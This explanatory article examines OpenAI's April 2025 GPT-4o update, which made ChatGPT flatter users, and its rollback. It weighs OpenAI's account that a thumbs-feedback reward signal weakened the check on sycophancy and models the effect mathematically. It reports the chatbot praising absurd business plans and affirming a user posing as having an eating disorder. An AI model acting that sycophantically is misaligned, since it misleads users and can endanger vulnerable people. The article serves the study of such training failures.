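# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: what it shows about training on user feedback

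## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the artificial intelligence company OpenAI released in late 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing from a very large body of text. OpenAI then trains the model further to answer questions and hold a conversation. In the spring of 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024 and revised several times since. OpenAI released another revision on 24 and 25 April 2025. Over the weekend users complained that ChatGPT now flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began to roll the update back.

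OpenAI explained the failure briefly on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the longer post, it attributed the behaviour to several changes acting together, giving as an example a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. If that account is right, the episode is a rare public case of a widely used model going wrong partly because it learned from its users' approval.

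### Sycophancy and the rule against it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the truth or the user's interests warrant. Accurate praise for a good poem is not sycophantic, but praising a clumsy poem because the user wrote it is. Sycophancy also takes forms other than praise. When OpenAI described the April update, it listed flattery along with validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to impulsive actions and reinforcing their negative emotions.

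The worry dated back to at least 2021. That year, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the analyst Ajeya Cotra distinguished three kinds of model: "saints" that perform perfectly, "sycophants" that tell users what they want to hear, and "schemers" that only pretend to be useful.

OpenAI also had a written rule on sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document it calls "our formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The first edition appeared in May 2024, and revisions followed in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models adhere to such documents. The edition of 12 February 2025, published ten weeks before the update, has a section on sycophancy (OpenAI, 2025), and the October 2025 edition contains the same text.

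The section distinguishes questions with objective answers from questions of judgement. When a question has an objective answer, the facts in the reply should not change with the user's phrasing. The model may acknowledge why someone would hold a view, but it should not adopt the view merely to agree. When the question is one of judgement, such as a request to critique some work, the model should be "a firm sounding board" and offer constructive criticism. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The acceptable reply finds something specific to like, suggests a sensory detail, and mentions that the poem does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The unacceptable reply is about as warm but does not mention the syllables. By this standard, omitting one criticism is a violation, although it is much milder than the behaviour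 that made headlines in April.

The February edition did permit white lies "necessary for being a good conversational partner", but a model could not tell a user who had cheated on his girlfriend that she would surely forgive him. By the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had ruled out white lies.

A Model Spec is a training target that a model can miss. OpenAI acknowledges in the October edition that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* uses the April update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do. People can disagree about how warm a chatbot ought to be, but ChatGPT's behaviour in late April broke a standard that OpenAI had published before the update.

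### How OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model

Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from the post of 2 May, in which OpenAI describes three stages. The company starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned to predict text but has no particular habits as an assistant. It then applies supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the training process scores the model's responses to prompts and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

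During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The company says it wants these signals to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users. These goals can conflict. For example, a wrong but flattering answer would score badly on a signal for correctness but might score well on a signal for what users enjoy. The relative weights decide whether training makes such answers more or less common. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their weighting "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". Its post doesn't give the full list of signals or their weights.

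According to OpenAI, the April update introduced an additional reward signal (the "thumbs signal") based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that ChatGPT users can give any answer. OpenAI considers the clicks often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A click records whether the user was pleased or displeased with an answer at that moment. It does not record why, or whether the advice turned out well a month later.

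OpenAI writes that it often tests many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combines them into a single new model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's store of information from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data, among others. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes engineers building many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes. OpenAI narrowed these to a handful, tested them on a share of its users, and chose a version that staff came to call HH. It replaced a version from late March, known internally as GG.

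This way of working makes the cause harder to identify. Each change in HH had looked beneficial by itself, and the problem appeared when they were combined. Testing the changes one at a time would not necessarily have revealed it, and observers who saw only the finished model could not tell which change to blame.

A model's behaviour in ChatGPT also depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions that OpenAI places before each conversation. OpenAI can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but changing the model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, means training again or swapping in a different model. The AI researcher Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the April release changed both the system prompt and the weights. OpenAI tried to undo the release in two steps.

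### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive. It does not mention a new reward signal. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and that it had put too little into the release notes.

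The first admission came by Saturday, April 26. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Altman had conceded the model "glazes too much", internet slang for heavy flattery, and had promised a fix. Meanwhile, users posted their conversations. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount. Another submitted a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, according to Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, the user reported, advised putting $30,000 into it.

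*The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report of one of the darker exchanges, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT supplied them. The same readiness to go along with the user was harmless in the café exchange, but here it could have encouraged someone to starve.

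These three examples show that the updated model would endorse absurd and dangerous premises, but not how often. Users chose which conversations to publish, and all three prompts were jokes or traps. OpenAI didn't give a rate in either of its posts, but it did confirm that the pattern was general enough to justify withdrawing the model.

OpenAI says its staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and that by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That day Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he also saw good parts in them. He promised some fixes the same day and more during the week. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* gives the date of his post.

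Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, in what Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI publicly called a first fix. The software developer Simon Willison published a comparison of the old and new prompts and at first blamed the old wording for the behaviour. He then added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase he suspected was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company replaced the model. Instructions can restrain a model that training has made sycophantic, but the tendency remains in the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made the same point during the episode, according to The Decoder.

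OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April. That day, teams that work on ChatGPT gathered at the company's San Francisco headquarters, in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room, to find out what had gone wrong. The full rollback took around 24 hours because, OpenAI says, it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday the 29th, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces the post. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that the older version was running for everyone by late Tuesday.

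Lambert says the episode lasted about three and a half days, but it was closer to five from when the first users received the update to when the last users lost it. Either way the exposure was large, because OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. That figure covers the whole service, and the company did not publish how many people talked to the new model before it rolled back the update.

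On 29 April, OpenAI announced the rollback and attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The post gave little detail, and Willison found it "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published a longer post that described the training covered above and the thumbs signal, and listed changes to the release process. Journalists reported the public events as they happened, so those dates are well established. The only sources for what happened inside the training are OpenAI and the employees who spoke to The New York Times.

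### Which version came back

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", but did not say which one. Two accounts differ on which version it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to GG, the version from late March, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024, but cites no source.

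OpenAI probably restored the GPT‑4o version from late March. On 2 May it wrote that it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its *Model Release Notes* list 27 March 2025 as the last GPT‑4o update before 25 April. The November update is two entries further back. Returning to it would also have undone the 29 January update, which moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and OpenAI did not announce that change. The notes may omit small changes, so the restored model may not have been identical to the 27 March one. But they match what employees told The New York Times, and nothing comparable supports the November date.

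A likely source of the confusion is how OpenAI names models for outside developers. It offered them the March version only under the rolling name chatgpt-4o-latest and had not yet given it a dated name. Anyone looking for the last dated snapshot before April could easily have found the one from November.

GG, the restored version, also had a reputation for sycophancy. Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions he meant. They also report that in March he and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. eWeek traced the complaints about flattery back to the update of 27 March. The rollback therefore took ChatGPT from a very sycophantic model to a less sycophantic one, and the April changes can account only for the difference between the two.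 GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5 took over that role in August 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

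## What does OpenAI say caused it, and how firm is that account?

OpenAI published two explanations of the April update, three days apart. The shorter one is more confident. OpenAI gave much more detail in the longer one but hedged most of it. Journalists have since reported what employees believed the cause was, and some of those accounts are more definite than either of OpenAI's official explanations.

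### What OpenAI wrote

On 29 April OpenAI said the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that as a result GPT-4o drifted towards answers that were supportive but insincere. OpenAI stated this cause without qualification but did not explain the mechanism. It did not mention reward signals, memory or fresher data, and "short-term feedback" could mean thumbs clicks, choices between two answers, or whether people came back the next day. It said it would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On this account, OpenAI had been right to learn from user approval but had measured it over too short a period.

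In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that the changes for user feedback, memory and fresher data each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It gave the thumbs signal as an example. It said it believed these changes had, "in aggregate", weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this had "likely" amplified the shift.

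In this account, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback played a smaller part than most people remember. OpenAI attributed the weakened check on sycophancy to all the changes together and described user feedback as amplifying the effect. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how fresher data could have contributed. OpenAI gave this account only four days after the rollback began, while it was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong.

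Later accounts dropped much of this caution. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) traces the problem to the thumbs buttons and mentions no other change, though it does hedge with "seemed". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the thumbs signal itself weakened the other reward models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former government technologists, quotes OpenAI on the thumbs signal and then on "these changes" weakening the primary signal, but omits the words "we believe in aggregate", so a reader would naturally take "these changes" to mean the thumbs signal. The brief also asserts that OpenAI put heavier weights on user satisfaction, although OpenAI had not published any weights.

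### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the rollback began, various teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to training, where they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. Unlike OpenAI's account, this one doesn't mention memory or fresher data, and it doesn't hedge. It also describes a slightly different fault. OpenAI wrote about adding a signal, whereas in this account the fault was too much weight, and the same signal might have been harmless with less. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI added the signal and then gave it too much weight.

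The teams had the training recipe and the model, so they were better placed than anyone outside to find the cause. But the reporters don't describe how the teams investigated. They could have retrained the model without the thumbs signal, inspected which answers the signal had rewarded, or picked the most likely cause from the list of changes, and these methods would deserve very different amounts of trust. Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit several other details to a stated number of employees, but they give no source for the finding about the cause. OpenAI was still calling its view an early assessment in its longer post that Friday. The evidence may have become firmer later, or the reporters may have presented a strong suspicion as a discovery.

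A Wall Street Journal investigation, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), goes further back. (The text also appears in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.) People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that it had learned from users' choices between two ChatGPT answers, collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and choose one. That success encouraged engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

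A warning made before the event is better evidence than an explanation made after it, because the people giving it did not know how things would turn out. But the warnings that Schechner and colleagues report seem to have been about user signals and safety in general, and the reporters do not mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks or flattery in connection with them. The reporters conclude that a shift towards user feedback "had helped" make GPT-4o sycophantic, which is a weaker claim than saying it was the only cause.

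Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed the cause in July 2025 on the company's own podcast, in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). He said that OpenAI uses a complicated mix of reward models and trains ChatGPT to prefer answers that would elicit more thumbs-ups, and that such signals, "if balanced incorrectly", can make a model more sycophantic. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, had already written on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in its use of feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Neither gave a measurement. Chen used the present tense two months after the rollback, so OpenAI had apparently kept training on thumbs feedback and changed only its balance with the other signals.

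### Was thumbs feedback new to the training?

OpenAI's two posts are not quite consistent on whether training on user feedback was new. On 29 April OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as if this were ordinary practice. On 2 May it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same kind of data. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had trained on the clicks, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. The blogger Sean Goedecke concluded that OpenAI had never used them for reinforcement learning before.

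OpenAI did not actually go that far, and there are at least three ways to reconcile its statements:

- OpenAI may have used the clicks elsewhere in its process, for instance to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, and turned them into a reward signal only in April. Willison and Goedecke would then be right, and both posts accurate.
- OpenAI may already have had a reward signal that drew on thumbs feedback and added another. The word "additional" allows this. So does OpenAI's description of the change as a way to "better incorporate user feedback", which suggests that some feedback was already there.
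- OpenAI may have written loosely on 29 April, naming the buttons because every user knows them, when the established signal was the head-to-head comparison.

OpenAI seems most likely to mean that it put old data to a new use, since it would hardly say it had "introduced" a signal it was already using. This matters less than it might seem, because the Journal reported that OpenAI was training GPT-4o on its users' preferences well before April, through the comparisons if not the clicks. Removing the thumbs signal from HH would therefore not have removed the influence of user approval, and GG could have become sycophantic without that signal.

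### Four claims of unequal strength

OpenAI's explanation of 2 May breaks down into four claims, and the company did not commit itself equally to all of them.

| Claim | How OpenAI put it on 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal built from thumbs feedback | "introduced", with no hedge |
| User feedback rewards agreeable answers | "can sometimes favor" them |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal | "we believe in aggregate" |
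| The combined changes made the model sycophantic | "early assessment", "may have played a part", "likely amplifying" |

There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI added the user-feedback signal. The company knows what it put into its training run, the statement reflected badly on it, and its employees' accounts are consistent with the statement. The only open question is how new the signal was.

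OpenAI offered no data for its claim that user feedback rewards agreeable answers. It did not say how often the thumbs signal had scored a flattering answer above a frank one. The A/B test gives indirect support. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the engineers had also been trying to make this sycophantic model better at science and coding, and users may have liked it partly for that. Of OpenAI's claims, this is the one outsiders are best able to test, because researchers don't need OpenAI's help to study whether ratings reward agreement.

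OpenAI has not said what its primary reward signal is, so nobody outside the company can check whether that signal lost influence. It could be a reward model trained on paid raters' judgements, a measure of adherence to the Model Spec, or a blend. Adding another signal would almost automatically reduce its influence somewhat, but whether the reduction was large enough to matter depends on how the signals were weighted.

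The timing is good evidence that something in the release caused the behaviour, but poor evidence that these changes did, since the rollback removed every change in HH at once. During the episode, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI offered a different cause, writing on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law records. Neither of OpenAI's posts lists the system message as a cause. The reported internal finding is the only public evidence that points to user feedback rather than the other changes, and nobody has described how the teams reached it.

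### What OpenAI left out

An outside researcher who wanted to test the explanation would need several facts that OpenAI did not give in either post:

- the weight of the thumbs signal, in absolute terms or relative to the other signals;
- how clicks became a reward, including whether OpenAI trained a reward model on them and how it treated answers that nobody rated;
- what the primary reward signal is and how OpenAI established that it had been restraining sycophancy;
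- the result of any ablation, meaning a version of HH retrained without the thumbs signal, or without the memory changes, and then compared with the original;
- a sycophancy score for GG and for HH on the same test.

OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could not have had a routine sycophancy score for HH, the April update, on the day of release. It could have produced one afterwards by giving the same prompts to HH and the previous model. An ablation would take more computing, because it means repeating part of the training. Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked how the April update had scored against the previous model on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, and what score a model needed for release.

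Lawsuits could force OpenAI to disclose more about how it trained GPT-4o, which the plaintiffs' lawyers have an obvious interest in learning. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company in early 2026. They concern suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users, and at least one killing of another person.

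### A later case in which OpenAI showed its evidence

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published exactly a year after the first sycophancy post, investigates why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. It traces the habit to a single reward signal. The investigation gives some idea of what OpenAI could have published about sycophancy.

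Staff first found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and "gremlin" 52% more often. After GPT-5.4 increased the habit again, they looked at where it was concentrated. "Nerdy", a personality users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged roughly 78 times as many mentions as the rest of ChatGPT's.

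OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Goblins also appeared for users who had not chosen Nerdy. Over the course of training, the rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggested that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data, so later models probably learned the habit partly from the model's own output.

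OpenAI did not publish a clean ablation here either. It removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. But readers can see which signal OpenAI suspected, which comparison pointed to it, and how often it rewarded the habit. A similar audit of the April update would have taken pairs of answers to the same prompt, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, and reported how often the thumbs signal scored the agreeing answer higher.

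The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 post. A program can count mentions of goblins, but someone has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic. OpenAI also wrote the sycophancy post within a week of the release, while the goblin investigation ran for months and produced new auditing tools. These differences excuse the thin account in May 2025, but they are less of an excuse for not adding figures once OpenAI had had time to collect them.

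### Does OpenAI benefit from this explanation?

Blaming a badly balanced reward signal is convenient for OpenAI, because engineers can turn the signal down without the company having to ask whether it should train on user approval at all. There were less comfortable explanations. Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive, said that the flattery had been trained in deliberately because users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality, as The Decoder reported. Georgetown Law points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams in the year before the update and to cuts in the time for safety testing. In the podcast, Chen described the episode more favorably, saying that a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users had not noticed it.

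On the other hand, the admission was against OpenAI's interests. The company told the public that it had rewarded its chatbot for pleasing people and had launched the update despite its own testers' unease. This is useful to the families now suing OpenAI, who accuse it of putting engagement ahead of safety. If OpenAI had only wanted a convenient explanation, it could have stopped at the vague post of 29 April or blamed the system message.

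The employees who spoke anonymously also pointed to user feedback. They had less reason to protect the company, and some of them told Schechner and colleagues about the earlier warnings, which reflect poorly on it. Their accounts are probably the best reason to believe that feedback played a substantial part. They are weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, because the employees may all be repeating a conclusion that circulated inside OpenAI after the war room.

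OpenAI's later conduct is also consistent with its account. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user-feedback signals did not become too powerful. Yet in a December 2025 memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, and one person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that these signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. OpenAI evidently thinks they strongly influence how people respond to its models, which makes it easier to believe that they could also push a model into flattery. But OpenAI intended to keep using them, so it had a reason to describe the April problem as an error of balance.

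## How can an added reward signal weaken the check on sycophancy?

OpenAI did not explain how adding a reward signal could weaken the influence of the primary one. This can happen because training acts on the sum of the signals, so the effect of each depends on the others.

### From several signals to one score

Suppose a developer scores every answer with several reward signals, r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives each one a weight. The total reward for an answer is then

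R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this weighted sum as the dominant practical approach to training on several goals at once. Published recipes differ mainly in what they include in the sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a language model from China whose developers combined checkable rewards, learned reward models and a reward for length with its own explicit weight. OpenAI's description of its own training fits this pattern.

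Training then pushes the model towards answers with a high total, but most recipes also penalize it for moving too far from the base policy (the model as it answered before this stage). The optimization pressure, β, sets the exchange rate between the two. When β is small, the model stays close to where it started, and when β is large, it chases reward. If training worked perfectly, the result would have a simple form:

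new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × R) ÷ Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This kind of training only raises or lowers the probability of answers the model could already give, according to their total reward.

To see what happens to flattery, sort the possible answers to a prompt into two groups, flattering and candid, and assume for now that all answers within a group get the same reward. The reward gap, G, is the reward for flattering answers minus the reward for candid ones. Dividing the formula for one group by the formula for the other cancels Z and leaves

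new odds of flattery = old odds of flattery × e^(β × G)

Let G be the total reward for a flattering reply minus the total reward for a candid one. Training makes flattery rarer if G is negative, more common if G is positive, and neither if G is zero. Because the total reward is a weighted sum of signals, G is the weighted sum of their individual gaps: G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …. A second signal that favours flattery can therefore make G positive even if the primary signal still favours candour by the same margin and keeps the same weight.

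### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy flatters the user in 20% of its answers, so the odds of flattery are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Let β be 5, and let the primary signal have a weight of 1 and score flattering answers 0.4 lower than candid ones, a gap of −0.4.

In this simple model, training on the primary signal alone holds sycophancy in check by multiplying the odds of flattery by e^(−2), about 0.135. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.034, which reduces flattery from 20% of answers to 3.3%.

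Suppose training also uses a thumbs signal that scores flattering answers 0.6 higher than candid ones, while the primary signal still scores them 0.4 lower. At a weight of 0.5, the thumbs signal contributes +0.3, so the combined gap is −0.1 and the model flatters in 13.2% of its answers. At a weight of 1, it contributes +0.6, so the combined gap is +0.2 and the rate is 40.5%. The two signals cancel at a weight of 0.67 (0.4 divided by 0.6). Above that weight, training produces more flattery than the base policy did, even though the primary signal is unchanged.

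Users can notice more flattery even if the gap doesn't change sign. At a weight of 0.5, the combined reward still favours candour, and training still reduces flattery compared with the base policy. But users saw the previous release, not the base policy. That release flattered in 3.3% of its answers, and the new one does so four times as often. OpenAI's claim that the check had weakened is therefore compatible with a total reward that still favoured candour, but too weakly to keep flattery at its previous level.

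How much a given gap matters depends on β. With the combined gap at +0.2, a β of 1 would raise flattery only from 20% to 23.4%, while a β of 10 would raise it to 64.9%. With the gap at −0.4, a β of 10 would reduce flattery to 0.5%. Optimizing harder, which means a higher β, therefore increases both the benefit of a well-balanced reward and the damage from a badly balanced one. Outsiders can't look up β, which in practice stands for a combination of things, including how long training runs and how heavily the developer penalizes departures from the base policy.

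### Why changes that look safe singly can fail together

The same arithmetic shows how changes that each looked beneficial to OpenAI could fail in combination.

In another invented example, the primary signal's gap is still −0.4 and the developer is considering three changes. Change A would shift the gap towards flattery by 0.2, and changes B and C would shift it by 0.15 each.

| Changes in the model | Combined gap | Flattering answers |
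|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 3.3% |
| A alone | −0.20 | 8.4% |
| B alone, or C alone | −0.25 | 6.7% |
| B and C | −0.10 | 13.2% |
| A with B, or A with C | −0.05 | 16.3% |
| All three | +0.10 | 29.2% |

Each change, tested alone, raises flattery by a few percentage points and leaves it well below the base rate of 20%. From the sum of these three increases, the developer would expect the combination to produce about 15%. The actual figure is nearly twice that, because the effects of the changes are additive in the gap rather than in the percentage. Change C adds 3.4 points alone and 12.9 points when added to the other two.

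The table also makes it harder to blame any single change. Removing any one of the three from the full combination brings flattery back below the base rate, so a team that removed A could report that A had caused the problem, and a team that removed B could report the same of B. Both would be right in a sense, but neither change would have done much damage without the others.

The overlap between signals can make this worse. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) works out what happens when a developer standardizes several rewards and then adds them up although they partly measure the same thing. Training counts what they have in common once for every reward that contains it. By the paper's formula, two equally weighted rewards with a correlation of 0.8 push on their components as if each weight were about a third larger than the one chosen. If several of a developer's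 signals each contain a little credit for warmth, warmth can end up with far more weight than anyone meant to give it. (The correction that the paper proposes for this did not improve accuracy on new problems, so the diagnosis is more useful than the remedy.)

Some changes in the April update may not have been changes to the rewards. Memory and fresher data could have affected the gap, for instance by giving the model more personal details to flatter users with, or they could have changed the base policy before any reward applied. The simple model allows for both possibilities.

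### Weights on paper and weights in practice

The worked example kept the primary signal's weight at 1 and added the thumbs signal on top. A developer might instead keep the total weight at 1 and reduce the primary signal's share. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4 and the primary signal 0.6, the gap is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the combined reward no longer discourages flattery.

If the total reward weight is fixed, even a harmless added signal weakens the check. Suppose the new signal rewards clear formatting, scores flattering and candid answers equally, and gets half the weight. The gap shrinks from −0.4 to −0.2 and flattery rises from 3.3% to 8.4%. Such dilution can at most return flattery to the base rate. Flattery can exceed that rate only if at least one signal scores it higher than candour. OpenAI evidently suspected more than dilution, since it thought user feedback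 could favour agreement.

An added signal can also dominate the total reward without any change in the weights if its scores vary more than the primary signal's. One common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up the rewards for each answer, and divides by the standard deviation of the totals within the group. Suppose the primary signal's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A gap of 0.4 between two answers' scores on that signal is then 0.8 standard deviations. If the developer adds an unrelated signal with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 2.06, and the same gap is only 0.19 standard deviations. The primary signal's influence has fallen by about three quarters, even though its weight is still 1.

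Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, saw a similar effect when they trained small models on mathematics with two rewards. One measured how many of a model's sampled answers agreed with each other, and the other how confident the model was in its wording. When they combined the two without first putting them on the same scale, the confidence reward outweighed the agreement reward in the training updates by roughly a factor of ten. The agreement reward then had almost no effect, and accuracy suffered.

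Putting the signals on the same scale helps but doesn't make the weights fully reliable. In *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. The length reward was much easier to earn. A small model reached the maximum length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score dropped. The researchers then tried to restore the priority of correctness in a larger model by reducing the weight on the length reward. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers ran over the limit. Answers ran over clearly more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

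This departs from the ideal formula, in which every reduction in weight has a smooth effect. The formula describes the result of perfect training, whereas a real model learns what is easiest first. If pleasing people is easier to learn than being right, which seems plausible, a developer could give a thumbs signal a modest weight and still get a model that mostly learned to please. Liu and colleagues worked with mathematics and length limits, so their result applies to chatbots only by analogy.

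They had more success with a design that gave the length reward only to correct answers. Changes in the weight then had predictable effects. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be to count a thumbs-up only when the answer had passed a separate honesty check, which would require the developer to have a good one.

### The general result

The two-group example assumes that all flattering answers get the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop that assumption in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model that has learned from people's judgements. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals, which is narrower than the flattery of April 2025. But their first theorem applies to any behaviour measurable in an answer, so it also covers excessive praise.

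They start from the same ideal training and show that

change in the behaviour = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × R)) ÷ Z

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. To estimate it here, one would draw many answers from the base policy and check whether those that show the behaviour tend to have large values of e^(β × R). If they do, training makes the behaviour more common, and if they tend to have small values, training makes it rarer. This check needs only the base policy and the reward, so it can be done before training.

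For a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as flattering or not, the formula becomes

change in rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the base rate, m₁ is the average of e^(β × R) over flattering answers, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. The worked example fits. With a combined gap of +0.2 and candid answers scored at zero, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34. The change comes to 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 ÷ 1.34, or 20.5 percentage points, which takes flattery from 20% to 40.5%.

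The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy is undecided and close to zero when the base policy almost always does the same thing. If the base policy flattered in only 1% of its answers, the same reward would raise that to 2.7%, which few users would notice. Shapira and colleagues conclude that on factual questions, the reward has little to amplify if the model is confident of the answer whatever the user thinks. On matters of taste and judgement, such as whether a business idea is any good, a model is more likely to produce both flattering and unflattering answers. That may be partly why so many of the April screenshots involved business plans and personal decisions, although users also had their own reasons for picking those.

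When β is small, the change is approximately β × p × (1 − p) × the average reward gap, so only the averages matter. In the example, at a β of 0.5 the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 points, close to the exact 1.65. By a β of 5 it is noticeably too low, giving 16 points instead of 20.5.

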